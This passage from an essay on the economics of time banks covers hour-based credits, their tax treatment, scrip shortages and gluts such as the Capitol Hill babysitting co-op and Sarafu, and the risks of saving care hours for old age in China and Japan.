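The membership also fits the theory. Respondents were highly educated but had quite low incomes. Such people have skills to offer and give up little pay by offering them, so *w* is low and they need only a modest *h* to stay.

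*Key Indicators of Time Bank Participation* (Collom, 2012) categorises all 6,712 hours exchanged by the 319 members and organisations of the Portland West Time Dollar Exchange in Maine, which ran from 2002 to 2006. Helping with events and programmes, for the time bank itself or for other organisations, accounted for 47.6 per cent of the hours, a much higher share than at other time banks Collom had studied. Sales and rentals of items came next, at 9.3 per cent.

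Technical computer work, such as repairs and websites, was among the least traded services, as the theory predicts. But so was companionship, which almost anyone can provide. A ledger of completed exchanges cannot explain either result, because it doesn't show whether a service was rarely offered or rarely requested. Friends may also keep each other company without reporting it. Skilled computer work isn't scarce everywhere. Boonstra, Klamer and colleagues (2013), in *Complementary Currency Systems*, list building websites among the services often seen in time banks, along with cooking lessons and transport. Many people build websites for fun and may well do it for a credit.

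The evidence therefore supports the prediction for repairs and other costly necessities, but gives less support to the idea that high pay alone keeps a skill out of time banks. Settling the question would require comparing the unanswered requests for each kind of help with what that work pays outside the time bank.

### Goods priced in hours

Shortages are easier to see when a scheme prices goods, because overpriced goods stay on the shelf. According to *A History of Timebanking*, Owen wanted his London exchange to let groups of co-operative producers trade directly with one another, without employers or merchants, at valuations based on labour time. Its labour notes covered the hours of work in an article and allowed for the cost of its raw materials. The holder could exchange them for anything that had taken the same amount of labour.

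Materials complicate the price. A shoemaker buys leather with ordinary money, so the exchange needs a rate between shillings and hours before it can add the leather to the labour. If an hour counts as sixpence, leather costing three shillings adds six hours. If the shoemaker takes ten hours over the shoes, the exchange prices them at sixteen hours, or eight shillings. A faster worker who takes six hours earns twelve hours, or six shillings, for an identical pair.

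If ordinary shops sell such shoes for seven shillings, anyone with labour notes will take the faster worker's pair, which they could resell at a profit, and leave the slower worker's. Repeated across hundreds of articles, this would empty the exchange of everything it had underpriced and leave it with overpriced goods, making the notes worth less to the next holder. Slow workers' goods would pile up first, along with anything that took many hours to make but that few people wanted.

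The obvious remedy is to credit the time that an average worker would need. Karl Marx criticised the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who wanted to build an economy on similar principles, for measuring value by the hours a person happens to spend. Marx argued that if Peter takes twelve hours to make something that Paul makes in six, Peter's extra six hours add no value. He thought that only competition between producers could establish how long a job needs to take, so an exchange that did away with competition would have no way to measure it. His objection is weaker against an exchange surrounded by ordinary shops, as Owen's was, because its valuers could check shop prices, though their valuations would then be market prices expressed in hours.

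Owen's exchange closed in 1834, and similar exchanges that others opened in provincial cities also failed. Time banks only partly avoid the problem of rewarding slow work. A member who takes three hours to mend a tap earns three credits, while one who takes half an hour earns half a credit. Setting a standard time for each task corrects this, but someone then has to decide how long mending a tap should take.

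### What tax offices make of an hour

Barter is taxable in many countries, so tax authorities also have reason to ask what an hour of help is worth. In the United States, a barter exchange must report its members' trades to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In one private letter ruling, the IRS considered an organisation that awarded points by the hour, "without regard to the type of service". Members paid no fee, those who received help took on no contractual debt, and those who gave it gained no contractual right to anything in return. The IRS regarded the points as merely a way to motivate volunteers to continue, and concluded that the organisation was not a barter exchange.

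Community Currencies Law's *Barter Exchange Tax Reporting Requirements* reports that several rulings on time dollars were also based on members not being able to easily convert them into US dollars. These arguments closely match the rules that Cahn set for time credits.

The ruling on hourly points deals only with the organisation's duty to report, and it binds the IRS only towards the taxpayer who asked for it. It does not settle whether the lawyer and the dog walker have each received taxable income, which remains in dispute. Supporters often claim more for the rulings than they establish. YES! Magazine's *Time Banking*, for example, concludes from them that members owe no tax on their credits.

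The value of a swap depends partly on whether it is taxed. Suppose a lawyer charges $60 an hour, a dog walker charges $15, and both pay tax at 20 per cent. If they sold their hours, the lawyer would keep $48 and the dog walker $12. If they swap an hour each untaxed, the lawyer is $33 worse off, because she gets a $15 dog walk instead of $48. The dog walker is $48 better off, because he gets $60 of advice instead of $12. Together they gain $15, which is the tax the state would have collected on $75 of paid work. So part of a time bank's advantage over paid work may come from tax the state doesn't collect.

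If the IRS instead applied the usual barter rule and taxed each of them on the market value of the help received, the lawyer would owe $3 and the dog walker $12. The dog walker would owe, in cash, as much as he keeps after tax from an hour of paid dog walking. Taxing credits at market prices would therefore fall hardest on the low-paid members whom the equal-hour rule is supposed to help, and would discourage them from asking for skilled help.

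The IRS has been less generous about charitable status. *Determination Letter 202308012* (2023) refused exemption to a non-profit that spent about a quarter of its time running a time bank, because the exchanges mainly benefited the members rather than the public. A time bank that is too informal to count as a barter exchange can therefore still fail to qualify as a charity.

### Chat and nursing at the same price

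Equal hours have also drawn criticism in China, where people often help in order to save for old age. In November 2026 Legal Daily reported the objections of Lu Dingliang, a Beijing lawyer who follows elderly care. Lu said that in many places the local community decides how many points an hour earns, and an hour's chat with an older person earns the same one coin as an hour of nursing a disabled person. He doubted that this was fair and proposed that each city set a common standard that scores work by its difficulty, its intensity and the expertise it requires.

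If a time bank weights hours so that law earns two points and dog walking one, the lawyer's hour buys two walks, and she breaks even if the pleasure of helping is worth $30 to her. At three points it need be worth only $15, and at four nothing. But the dog walker then has to work longer to repay an hour of advice. His gain from that hour falls from $45 under equal weighting to $30 at two points, $15 at three and nothing at four, where the two are trading at market prices.

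In a scheme for old age, weighting hours by the type of help may leave volunteers worse off. A student who teaches smartphone skills for 86 hours can expect 86 hours of help under the equal-hour rule, whatever help she turns out to need. If nursing cost three coins an hour, the same balance would buy her fewer than 29 hours of it. Most volunteers can only offer light help, and many will need heavy care themselves one day, so the equal-hour rule gives them a kind of insurance. The scheme bears the burden, since it takes in hours of conversation and promises hours of nursing. Weighting would make that promise easier to keep by reducing the hours of nursing owed to each volunteer.

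Lu's other recommendations reduce the need for a scale. He wants ordinary volunteers to stick mainly to light work such as keeping people company and running errands, because most are healthy older people with no training in care. Hardly any of them would then earn the higher scores. He also warns that a time bank could turn into disguised employment, and a coin that rises with expertise looks more like a wage. An American time bank that adopted such a scale would lose one of the facts the IRS relied on, that points depended on hours alone.

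Weighting also makes verification harder, because the ledger has to be right about what volunteers did as well as who helped and for how long. A volunteer who sat and chatted then has a reason to record the visit as care.

### Who ranks the work

Lu's three criteria can rank the same tasks differently. Sitting up all night with a confused patient is more of a strain than filling in a complicated benefit claim, but it needs less formal expertise.

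| Task | Difficulty | Intensity | Expertise | Total | Total if expertise counts double | Total if intensity counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night with a confused patient | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Complicated benefit claim | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Either job can come out ahead, or the two can tie, depending on how much weight each criterion gets. Measuring the work more carefully would not settle this, because people disagree about what should be rewarded. The economists Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel, in their model of a participatory economy, would pay for time, effort and sacrifice, which favours the night sitter. Someone worried about a shortage of experts would value the benefit claim more.

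A time bank could use outside wages to rank different kinds of work without anyone having to announce a ranking, but Cahn designed time credits to escape that ranking. Warren left the comparison to each person's judgment, which works for two people striking a bargain but doesn't guide a scheme that has to post the same credit for everyone. Mizushima dropped her weighted points before she opened her labour bank. Members of a small time bank could vote on a scale, but they would be ranking their neighbours' work in front of them, and the lowest scores would probably go to frail members who can offer only a phone call or some company.

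Lu proposes that the city set the scores for different kinds of help, which it has the power to do. Officials could raise the score for night care when too few people volunteer, much as an employer raises a wage. Each change would also alter what people could get for hours they had already saved. Someone who had banked a hundred hours of conversation could exchange them for less night care than before, so officials would be changing the value of help that people gave years earlier.

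## How credits are issued, spent and hoarded

Even at a fixed rate, what a saved hour will buy depends on how many hours other members hold and whether they want more. Both depend on how the credits were created.

Time banks and LETS run on mutual credit, so credits are created only when somebody spends, and each one is matched by another member's debt. In other schemes an organiser issues the credits, as Ithaca did with its notes and Nanjing does with the free hours it gives some older residents. Nobody has to go into debt for these credits, so members' holdings can add up to more than zero, but the organiser has to decide how many to issue.

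### Why everyone cannot save at once

Suppose a time bank has 100 members and each wants to save five hours in case of illness. Together they want 500 hours, but their balances sum to zero. If every account starts at zero, everybody offers help and nobody asks for it, so nobody earns any hours. Each member is being prudent, but a member who puts off asking for help takes away someone else's chance to earn. If 60 members did save five hours each, the other 40 would owe 300 hours, an average of seven and a half each.

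The organiser can solve this by issuing 500 hours or by letting members go into debit. A debit limit of five hours gives all 100 members the reserve they wanted before anyone has earned anything, because someone with a balance of zero can still spend five hours. The debit limit works only if members are as willing to go into debt as to spend savings. The moral debt that Cahn had in mind should encourage people to repay, but it may also discourage them from asking for help.

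### The Capitol Hill babysitting co-op

A babysitting co-operative in Washington, D.C., experienced both a shortage and a surplus of credits. It began in the late 1950s and grew from about 20 families in the early 1960s to more than 200 a decade later. Members minded one another's children and paid in scrip, paper coupons each worth half an hour of sitting. Two former members, Sweeney and Sweeney (1977), told the story in an economics journal article, *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis*, and the economist Paul Krugman later made it famous.

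Each couple received 20 hours' worth of coupons on joining and gave back 20 on leaving. Couples also contributed 14 hours' worth a year to run the co-op. The administrators spent some of these coupons and saved the rest, which left fewer for members to use. With 200 couples, the dues came to 2,800 hours a year, so if the administrators had spent only 2,400, couples would have ended the year with an average of two hours less each.

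The couples wanted more coupons to cover several evenings out in a row. They stayed in and looked for chances to babysit, but a couple could babysit only when another couple went out, so hardly anyone could earn coupons. One former member recalled that people would have killed for scrip. The co-op tried requiring couples to go out a certain number of times, but the rule failed because it added no coupons, and the ones that one couple had to spend went to another couple that also wanted to save them.

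The co-op then started giving new couples 30 hours while still asking for only 20 back. Once couples had a comfortable reserve, they went out more, which let others earn, and the slump ended.

The new rule kept adding scrip even after there was enough. Suppose 200 couples hold 20 hours each, or 4,000 in all. If every couple eventually leaves and is replaced, the leavers return 4,000 hours and the newcomers receive 6,000, so the average rises to 30. After another complete turnover it is 40, provided that leavers spend any hours above the 20 they must return. Eventually most couples had more scrip than they would need for a long while and saw no reason to give up an evening to earn more, so parents who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

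When the Sweeneys wrote, the babysitting co-op had a shortage of sitters. They blamed the growing supply of scrip and the fixed price of half an hour per coupon. Because prices could not rise, the excess scrip led to a shortage. Few members saw the problem as monetary, and most thought that others "are not doing their part".

The story comes from a four-page comment by two insiders with a point to make, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. But it shows a risk for any scheme that treats a balance as a measure of effort, because a low balance may reflect a lack of requests rather than unwillingness to help. During the slump, a couple could offer to sit every night and earn nothing because everyone else was saving.

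### How much scrip a group can stand

In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) tried to find the right amount of scrip. They had file-sharing networks in mind, but they open with the babysitting co-op, which their model fits well. In each round, one randomly chosen member wants a service. Members who can provide it decide whether to volunteer, and one randomly chosen volunteer does the job for one coupon.

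Members in this model keep a threshold balance: they volunteer while they hold fewer than a certain number of coupons and stop when they reach it. The reason is that a coupon earned tonight only becomes useful on the day the couple would otherwise have run out. Let *c* be what an evening of sitting costs a couple, *v* the value of an evening out, *d* the weight they put on a benefit one week away compared with the same benefit now, and *J* the number of weeks until they would run out. They will sit if

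*c* ≤ *v* × E[*d*^*J*],

where E is the average over the possible values of *J*. If an evening out is worth 1, sitting costs 0.8 and *d* is 0.99, sitting pays when the couple will need the coupon within about 22 weeks. The more coupons they already hold, the later that day comes, until sitting is no longer worth the trouble.

In a large group there is nearly always a volunteer, so a request fails mainly when the person asking has no coupon. If a share *z* of members have none, the average gain per request is (1 − *z*)(*v* − *c*). Issuing more coupons reduces *z* and makes members better off. It also makes coupons easier to earn, because more members have reached the threshold at which they stop volunteering and fewer compete for each job. People who can earn easily need a smaller reserve, so they lower their thresholds, which leaves even fewer people willing to work. Once the average holding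 passes a critical level, no positive threshold is stable and nobody volunteers.

The change is abrupt. In one of their illustrative calculations, the system did well with an average of 10.25 coupons per member but had collapsed at 10.5. Because the best amount of scrip is just below the amount that causes collapse, a designer who does not know members' habits exactly should issue somewhat less than the estimated best amount. An organiser who issues credits to pay bills has a strong temptation to issue too many, as some of Argentina's barter clubs did.

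#### Whether prices could do the job

Raising the price of a service from one coupon to two has the same effect as halving everyone's scrip, so a co-op could in principle correct a glut by charging more and a slump by charging less. Kash and colleagues recommend such adjustments, provided they are slow enough for members to ignore future changes. Otherwise, couples who expect sitting to be cheaper next month have a reason to stay in this month, which would deepen a slump. *Monetary Paradoxes of Baby-Sitting Cooperatives* (2021) argues that flexible prices cannot fix the problem at all. It also finds that members of such a co-op can trade too much, so banning some trades that both sides agree to can leave people better off.

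Time banks cannot lower prices, because the equal-hour rule fixes them. Lower prices also would not help the 100 members who all want to save. Existing savings would go further, but balances in a mutual credit system add up to zero at any price, and members already in debt would have to work longer to repay.

#### Hoarders and altruists

In the model, a hoarder keeps working for coupons no matter how many they already have. Hoarders take coupons out of circulation, which leaves other members short, and the remedy is to issue more. They also prevent a collapse, because someone is always willing to work for another coupon.

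An altruist helps whether or not the other person can pay. A few altruists make everyone else better off, but if there are too many, other members can rely on them and stop volunteering, just as they stop when there is too much scrip. Kash and colleagues calculate how many is too many if each altruist can meet one request in a hundred, each member makes one request a day, and the effort of helping is a tenth of the benefit of being helped. With 1,145 altruists, only about one request in 100,000 goes unmet. A member who discounts the future by 0.01 per cent a day in effect counts 10,000 future requests, and can expect the altruists to miss a tenth of one. That loss is no greater than the effort of helping once, so the member has no reason to earn a coupon.

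The most devoted helper in a time bank could be an altruist or a hoarder. An altruist helps her neighbours without logging the hours, so they need fewer credits. A hoarder logs every hour but never asks for help, so other members owe the hours she has saved. Schemes that encourage people to save hours for old age create hoarders deliberately.

The model leaves out much that matters in a real time bank. For example, it has only one service, so it cannot represent a group where many members offer company but none offers plumbing.

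### Matching instead of saving

*Organizing Time Exchanges* (Andersson, Cseh and colleagues, 2021) reports that members of time banks often find credits easier to earn than to spend. The babysitters had the same trouble during the glut. But people who offer lessons and want plumbing would have it too, and a smaller supply of credits would not help them. The paper treats the difficulty as one of coordination. A human coordinator can spot two members who want each other's help, but will probably miss a chain of four.

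In their system, members tell a computer how many hours they can give, which services they would accept, and the most they would want of each. The computer then arranges as many hours of exchange as possible while making sure that all members get back exactly as much time as they give and nobody receives unwanted help. The following exchange, with trades added, comes from a worked example in Andersson and colleagues' later *Corrigendum*. Each person can give up to three hours.

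| Member | Would accept | Gives | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | Childcare (3), tutoring (1) | 2 to the hairdresser, 1 to the childminder | 3 of childcare |
| Hairdresser | Gardening (2), tutoring (3) | 2 to the childminder, 1 to the tutor | 2 of gardening, 1 of tutoring |
| Childminder | Gardening (1), hairdressing (2) | 3 to the gardener | 1 of gardening, 2 of hairdressing |
| Tutor | Hairdressing (1) | 1 to the hairdresser | 1 of hairdressing |

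The gardener, childminder, hairdresser and tutor exchange ten hours in total, and every account ends at zero, so nobody has credits to hoard or a debt to repay. If they could only swap in pairs, the gardener and the childminder would trade an hour each, as would the hairdresser and the tutor, for a total of four hours.

When several arrangements give the same total number of hours, a fixed order of priority decides between them. The program does this by weighting each hour. In the example, every hour counts 78,732 points, plus 6,561 if the first person in the order receives it, 729 for the second, 81 for the third and 9 for the last. The 78,732 points are large enough that an arrangement with more hours always scores higher, whoever receives them.

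Members have no reason to misreport, but only if their preferences are simple, meaning that they consider all acceptable hours equally good, up to the limits they have set. Someone who removes a service from the list can then only lose hours, and someone who adds an unwanted service risks getting it. If the gardener much preferred childcare to tutoring, she might do better by pretending to refuse tutoring. When preferences are unrestricted, no system can be efficient, keep everyone's hours balanced, ensure that nobody loses by joining and remove every reason to lie. Vikram Manjunath and Alexander Westkamp found an error in the original proof for the simple case. Andersson and colleagues replaced the faulty part, and the theorem still holds.

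Other designs drop the equal-hour rule to allow for finer preferences. In *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (2019), a computer finds a price for each service, and members whose skills others value more get a better set of services in return. *Efficient and fair trading mechanisms for resource exchange in market design* (2020) lets members rank services and keep some of their hours for themselves.

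Requiring members to give as much as they receive each month can also exclude people when they need help most. A woman recovering from an operation can give nothing that month, so she would receive nothing. Carrying a balance from one month to the next lets people be helped first and repay later. Members of a time bank would probably want both a matching round for routine exchanges and a ledger for everything else.

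### Debts and members who leave

Kash and colleagues found that small groups who pool their scrip usually benefit other members as well as themselves, since nobody in the group has to go without help because they lack a coupon. They concluded that letting members borrow scrip would bring many of the same benefits if designers could prevent abuse. Borrowing is built into a LETS. Nobody in the Comox Valley could have traded until a first buyer went into debit, so a member who went into debit helped the others.

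A debit limit restricts how much each member can owe, but it also makes hoarding more harmful. In a group of 100 with a limit of five hours, the other 99 members can owe at most 495 hours in total. If one member earns 200 hours and never spends them, the rest must together be 200 hours in debt, which uses up about two-fifths of what they can owe. A limit on credit balances would deal with this, but it would also discourage the most active helper from continuing.

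If someone leaves a 100-member group owing 40 hours, the remaining 99 members together hold 40 hours more in credits than they owe. The group can charge each of them about 24 minutes to clear the debt, or it can leave the abandoned account on the books, which has the same effect as an organiser issuing 40 new hours. In a group where everyone is trying to save, these extra credits could help trade. Members who leave with unspent credits offset part of the increase.

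The damage is more likely to be to trust, because people who have seen a neighbour take 40 hours and disappear may be slower to help the next person in debit. The Tasmanian exchange expelled two traders for leaving such a debt elsewhere. Letting members see each other's balances, as the first LETS did, is a reasonable safeguard among people who meet at the shops. A debit limit protects strangers better, because it caps the loss at a known amount. The limit would have to be low if credits paid for food and rent, since a person could then live on the debt before leaving.

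### Ithaca's notes

Ithaca HOURS avoided individual debts because the organisers issued the notes. They gave some to people and businesses who agreed to be listed as accepting them, and put others into circulation through grants and interest-free loans. Notes later accumulated at popular shops. Owners who had more HOURS than they could spend could not exchange them at a bank, so they had to find suppliers or staff who would accept them, or else stop taking them.

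Paul Glover spent years helping businesses find ways to spend the Ithaca HOURS they took in. People who have tried to explain the currency's decline usually point to his departure from the city and to the spread of payment cards, which left shoppers carrying less paper money of any kind. Glover himself thought a local currency needs at least one full-time organiser to keep it moving. Both explanations are plausible, but paper notes leave no record of who held them or for how long, so nobody can say how many HOURS were sitting unspent when trade slowed.

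### Sarafu

Sarafu is a digital currency run by Grassroots Economics, a Kenyan non-profit foundation, and people pay with it by mobile phone. One unit was worth about one Kenyan shilling, although users generally could not exchange it for shillings. The foundation published every transaction from late January 2020 to mid-June 2021. Registered accounts rose from 8,354 to almost 55,000 in that period. From April 2020, as the pandemic cut incomes, monthly volumes reached almost ten times the February level.

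New accounts received 400 Sarafu, later reduced to 50. Mattsson, Criscione and Takes (2022), in *Circulation of a digital community currency*, report that users could get more once staff had verified their details, and that the foundation created currency to reward people for trading and for referring others. The supply therefore grew with the number of sign-ups, whether or not the new users had anything to sell.

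Mattsson, Luedtke and Takes (2022), in *Inverse estimation of the transfer velocity of money*, measured how much of this money people used. The usual method divides the value of all payments by the average amount in existence and the length of the period:

302.47 million ÷ (13.55 million × 72.35 weeks) ≈ 0.31 payments per unit per week.

They also traced units through individual accounts and found that people had held the money they spent for an average of 1.4 weeks, which means each of those units changed hands about 0.70 times a week. The two figures can both be right only if much of the currency never moved. About 5.9 million Sarafu, or 44 per cent of the total, could have covered all the payments, so the other 56 per cent was in effect idle.

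Active users in Nairobi's poor settlements seem to have been short of Sarafu. Units there changed hands about three times a week from April to July 2020, and Mattsson and colleagues infer that the foundation either issued too little or did not get it to the people keenest to spend. Yet over the whole period, only about a third of Nairobi's Sarafu was in regular use. The city had a glut and a shortage at the same time. The average holding per member, which is the quantity that matters in the scrip model, would have hidden this.

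In October 2020 the foundation cancelled 26.7 per cent of all Sarafu in two days, mainly in inactive accounts. The cancelled money had been idle for 25 weeks on average, and 89.8 per cent of it had never changed hands since its creation. In Nairobi the cancellation removed 7.6 million Sarafu from 11,000 accounts. Spending there did not change noticeably, which is strong evidence that the idle balances had not been helping the people who traded.

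In Kinango Kwale, a poor rural area where people had used such currencies for years, old balances came back into use in the weeks around the cancellation. Mattsson and colleagues think seasonal hunger is the most likely cause, but the foundation had announced the cancellation in advance, so people also had a reason to spend money they were about to lose.

#### What the rewards invited

A payment for joining gives people a reason to open an account, and possibly several, without intending to trade. A referral bonus rewards whoever recruits them. The cancelled balances in Nairobi averaged about 690 Sarafu per account, more than the joining grant, so some of the idle money was probably verification payments and bonuses. The published account file combines rewards with other new money, so it does not show what each reward achieved.

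The reward for trading is harder to judge. Two friends could collect it by sending the same 100 Sarafu back and forth without doing anything for each other. In most of the local networks, Mattsson and colleagues found far more loops of two or three accounts than in comparable random networks, and they interpret these loops as a sign that money was circulating locally. Neighbours who buy from each other produce such loops, but so would the two friends. The loops are not evidence of abuse, but a scheme that rewards a pattern of payments cannot safely treat that pattern as proof that it is working.

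The foundation later began charging a small monthly fee on balances, which discourages hoarding but also penalises anyone saving for a bad season. It regarded the single national currency as a stopgap. Ruddick's *Sarafu Network Community Asset Vouchers, 2022-2023* (2023) covers about 20,000 users of the successor system, in which many groups issue their own vouchers, each unit worth ten shillings of the issuer's products. A group that issues too many now has to honour them with its own goods.

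### Sardex

Sardex, a mutual-credit network that began in Sardinia in 2009, mostly serves businesses, and one unit equals one euro. Ancona, Ricci and colleagues analysed all its transactions over three years in *Imitation and Heterogeneity Shape the Resilience of Community Currency Networks* (2025).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 14,649 | 22,657 | 13,704 |
| Businesses among them | 5,461 | 5,343 | 4,744 |
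| Total spending | €60.2m | €61.7m | €55.7m |
| Spending per business | €9,400 | €9,800 | €9,950 |

The loss of businesses matters more than the fall in total users, because most of those who left were consumers who spent very little. Total spending fell by almost 10 per cent in 2024, but the average business that stayed spent slightly more than before, so the decline came from firms dropping out.

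Ancona and colleagues also tracked the core of the network, the users among whom a payment can eventually return to whoever made it. The core shrank over the three years, while the share of users who received credits from it but did not pay them back into it grew. Those users are like the Ithaca shop with a full till. A firm that keeps earning credits it has no use for is in effect lending to the rest of the network without interest, so its owner has good reason to ask for euros instead.

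## Redeeming saved hours decades later

In schemes that save hours for old age, members help now and keep their credits for ten, twenty or forty years. Jiang Xinlei, the student who teaches smartphone skills in Nanjing, holds 86 hours and will normally have to wait until about 2066 to spend them. Her help will then come from someone other than Wang, the 82-year-old she helped. That person has not agreed to provide it and may not have been born yet.

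Liu and Guo (2024), in *On the Credit Risk and Alleviation of Time Bank*, describe a relay in which a younger person helps an older one and later gets help from somebody younger still. They compare the credit earned to an insurance policy that carries a risk of default and has no outside guarantor. This risk deters some people. In a Tianjin survey they cite, 64 of the 88 people who did not want to join feared getting back less than they put in.

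### When the next generation is smaller

Suppose 1,000 people save 100 hours each, and only 700 people are helping by the time the savers are old. To redeem all the saved hours, each helper must give 100,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 143 hours, about 43 per cent more than each saver gave. The helpers earn credits for this work, so they are owed 100,000 hours when they grow old. If the next group of helpers shrinks in the same proportion, to 490, each must give about 204 hours.

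Not everyone claims, however. If *S* savers hold *h* hours each and claim a share *r* of them from *W* helpers, each helper must give

*h* × *r* × *S* ÷ *W* hours.

With 1,000 savers and 700 helpers, the burden on each helper does not rise if savers claim only 70 per cent of their hours. Some savers will die before claiming, and others never meant to claim. Monneta's *Fureai Kippu*, a web page on the Japanese schemes, cites studies in which only 9 per cent of volunteers gave saving for their own old age as their main motive, and most said they did not intend to redeem their credits.

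Low redemption today is weak evidence that few people will claim their hours later. In Wuling, a village in Henan province, members of a time bank saved more than 9,000 hours in its first six years and spent 4,800, a little over half, according to Peking University's Institute of Population Research. If savers only ever claimed about that share, there would still be enough helpers after the fall from 1,000 to 700. But the Institute thinks some Chinese savers leave hours unspent because they cannot find a service they want. Healthy people of 60 also cannot know whether they will turn down help at 80.

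A shrinking workforce also strains state pensions, but a government can make workers pay higher contributions, whereas nobody can make volunteers give 43 per cent more hours. If the 700 helpers give only 100 hours each, 30,000 hours of promised help will not be delivered.

### Ways to back the promise

A scheme can prepare for this by finding help from elsewhere or by limiting what people can claim.

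| Method | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | Sets money aside before it is needed | Nanjing | The money may grow more slowly than carers' wages |
| City guarantee | Commits the city to making good any shortfall | St. Gallen, Switzerland | A later council has to find the money |
| Bought-in services | Paid carers replace missing volunteers | Shanghai | The carers come from the same smaller generation |
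| Cap on hours | Limits what each saver can claim | St. Gallen | Discourages the most active helpers |
| Transfer to relatives | Lets an older relative use the hours now | Nanjing and Shanghai | Useless to savers with no relative who needs help |

Paying for the 30,000 missing hours would take about 17 full-time carers for a year, at 1,800 hours each, or fewer than two carers if the claims were spread over ten years. A city could afford this for a scheme of 1,000 savers, and wages can draw people into care from other jobs, which time credits are unlikely to do. A scheme that promised care to a whole population would have to hire so many carers that their wages would rise.

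Transferring saved hours to someone else changes when people claim them. If a student gives her hours to a grandmother who needs help this year, today's volunteers do the work, and the next generation owes that many fewer hours.

The Nansha district of Guangzhou went furthest in setting money aside. The Institute reports that volunteers earned 12 coins an hour and that the district put 1.9 yuan in a dedicated account for every coin, or 22.8 yuan for each hour. Members could also spend coins on household goods. Even if nobody had spent any of the 920,000 hours that Nanjing volunteers had stored by June 2026, backing them at 22.8 yuan an hour would take about 21 million yuan, or some 220 yuan per volunteer.

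A sum fixed in yuan buys less care as wages rise. If carers' pay grows 3 per cent a year for 40 years and the reserve earns no interest, the money set aside for one hour will pay for about 18 minutes. Unless its returns keep up with wages, a cash reserve brings back the inflation problem that Mizushima had hoped to avoid by saving hours.

### Shanghai's rules since January 2026

The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *Administrative Measures*, in force since 1 January 2026, combine most of these methods. A volunteer earns one coin for each hour of help, normally up to four a day, and can store any number. The volunteer can exchange coins for help, but not for goods, from age 65, or from 60 in some cases of special hardship.

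Volunteers can use some coins before old age. Once they have saved 50, they may spend 30 per cent of any further coins on services from the city's list or on cultural, travel, sports and health activities. Someone who starts at 60 and gives three hours a week will have earned 780 coins by 65. They can spend up to 219 of these early, which is 30 per cent of the 730 earned after the first 50. At least 561 remain for help in old age, unless the volunteer gives them away. Volunteers can pass coins to relatives or friends at any time, or donate them to the platform, which can pass them to poor or disabled older people.

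The benefits give people a reason to volunteer before old age. They also reduce later claims, because each coin spent on an exhibition is one less hour of care to provide in the future. The city is looking to businesses and cultural organisations to supply these benefits.

The rules require city and district officials to monitor deposits and withdrawals every month. If requests in a district exceed the supply of help for three months in a row, the district must draw on its reserve fund or other resources to buy services on the market. The city can also bring in help from other districts. After a natural disaster or a public health emergency, officials may freeze coins or postpone redemption.

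A district must use its reserve when the trigger is met, but only districts "with the means" may set one up, and none has to. A district without a reserve would have to pay from its ordinary budget when demand was high. Three months is also a long wait for someone who has just come home from hospital, and a freeze during an epidemic could stop help when isolated people need it most.

With no limit on total savings, a volunteer who works four hours every day could earn 1,460 coins a year, which adds to the exposure. Hongqiao subdistrict was more cautious during its trial. According to Sixth Tone's *Who Will Care for China's Aging Population?*, officials there limited daily earnings because they feared that too few volunteers would be available to honour the coins.

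The city has already changed the terms once. Its 2021 notice on the "Elderly-Care Time Bank" set the usual age for receiving help at 70 and excluded cleaning, cooking and laundry. The new rules lowered the age to 65 and allowed cleaning and laundry. Both changes favour savers, but they also let people claim sooner and ask for more tiring work. A future administration short of helpers could reverse them.

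### Nanjing's fund and its free hours

Volunteers in Nanjing can redeem their hours from age 60, or earlier if they become disabled. They can also transfer hours to a spouse, parent, grandparent or child who is at least 60, or donate them to a public pool. Legal Daily describes a 74-year-old volunteer, whom it calls Hong Shougui, who has been saving hours since the platform opened in 2019. When she had a high fever in 2026 and her husband was too ill to help, she phoned a volunteer, who took her to hospital and stayed with her through registration, tests and collecting her medicine.

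Hong's case shows that redemption works after seven years in a city with 94,000 registered volunteers, but it is much less informative about Jiang's chances after forty years.

Nanjing backs its scheme with a special fund, which the Institute says draws on state welfare lottery proceeds and donations. The city's charity federation holds the fund, which covers risks to the scheme, free hours for priority groups and payments to volunteers who close their accounts. These groups include people over 80 who live apart from their children, and disabled people in their sixties and seventies who live alone on income support.

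The free hours help people who were already frail when the scheme began and had no chance to save. They also add to what the city owes, because volunteers earn credits for providing them, and no other member's debt offsets those credits. By July 2021 volunteers had stored 124,416 hours and older people had redeemed 121,623. The citywide scheme was less than two years old, so most of the redeemed hours were probably free ones, and the volunteers who provided them were still waiting to be repaid.

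A volunteer who has to close an account, for example after moving their official household registration to another city, receives a single payment based on 10 per cent of the latest official hourly rate for part-time work. If that rate were 20 yuan and the payment covered each stored hour, Jiang would receive 172 yuan for her 86 hours, a poor return for anyone who volunteered to secure care later. But if the payment were higher, people could volunteer for the money and then leave, and the fund would have to pay out long before anyone needed care.

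### Japan's fureai kippu

Japan is the only country where people have been saving hours for old age long enough to test whether they can redeem them decades later. Most of Mizushima's first members were in their thirties and forties in 1973, so they reached 75 between about 2000 and 2018. According to Hayashi's *Japan's Fureai Kippu Time-banking in Elderly Care*, Mizushima's network had 4,000 members in 326 branches in 1992. By 2003, only 36 branches and a few hundred active members remained, and they exchanged 1,234 hours that year. A woman whose local branch had closed would have had little chance of redeeming the hours she had saved.

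Hayashi attributes the decline mainly to Mizushima's death, but thinks the rule that only people with credits could get help may have mattered as much. People who became too frail to earn credits could get no more help once they had used up their own and any donated to them, while active members often had no relative who needed help.

The later *fureai kippu* groups, most of which began with volunteers caring for frail older people at home, got round this by letting people without credits pay a small fee. Hayashi distinguishes three ways of handling the money:

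- The organisation keeps all the fees, and volunteers receive only hours.
- Volunteers choose between hours and cash.
- Volunteers bank a set number of hours and receive cash for the rest.

The fees gave the groups an income and let people join who were already too frail to earn credits. They also made the groups vulnerable to cheaper competition. The number of branches rose from 113 in 1992 to 302 in 1998, but in 2000 the government introduced compulsory long-term care insurance. Older people who qualified paid the equivalent of £1.70 for an hour of home help, compared with £6 to £8 from a *fureai kippu* group, and many users left. Most volunteers stayed because their main aim was to help others.

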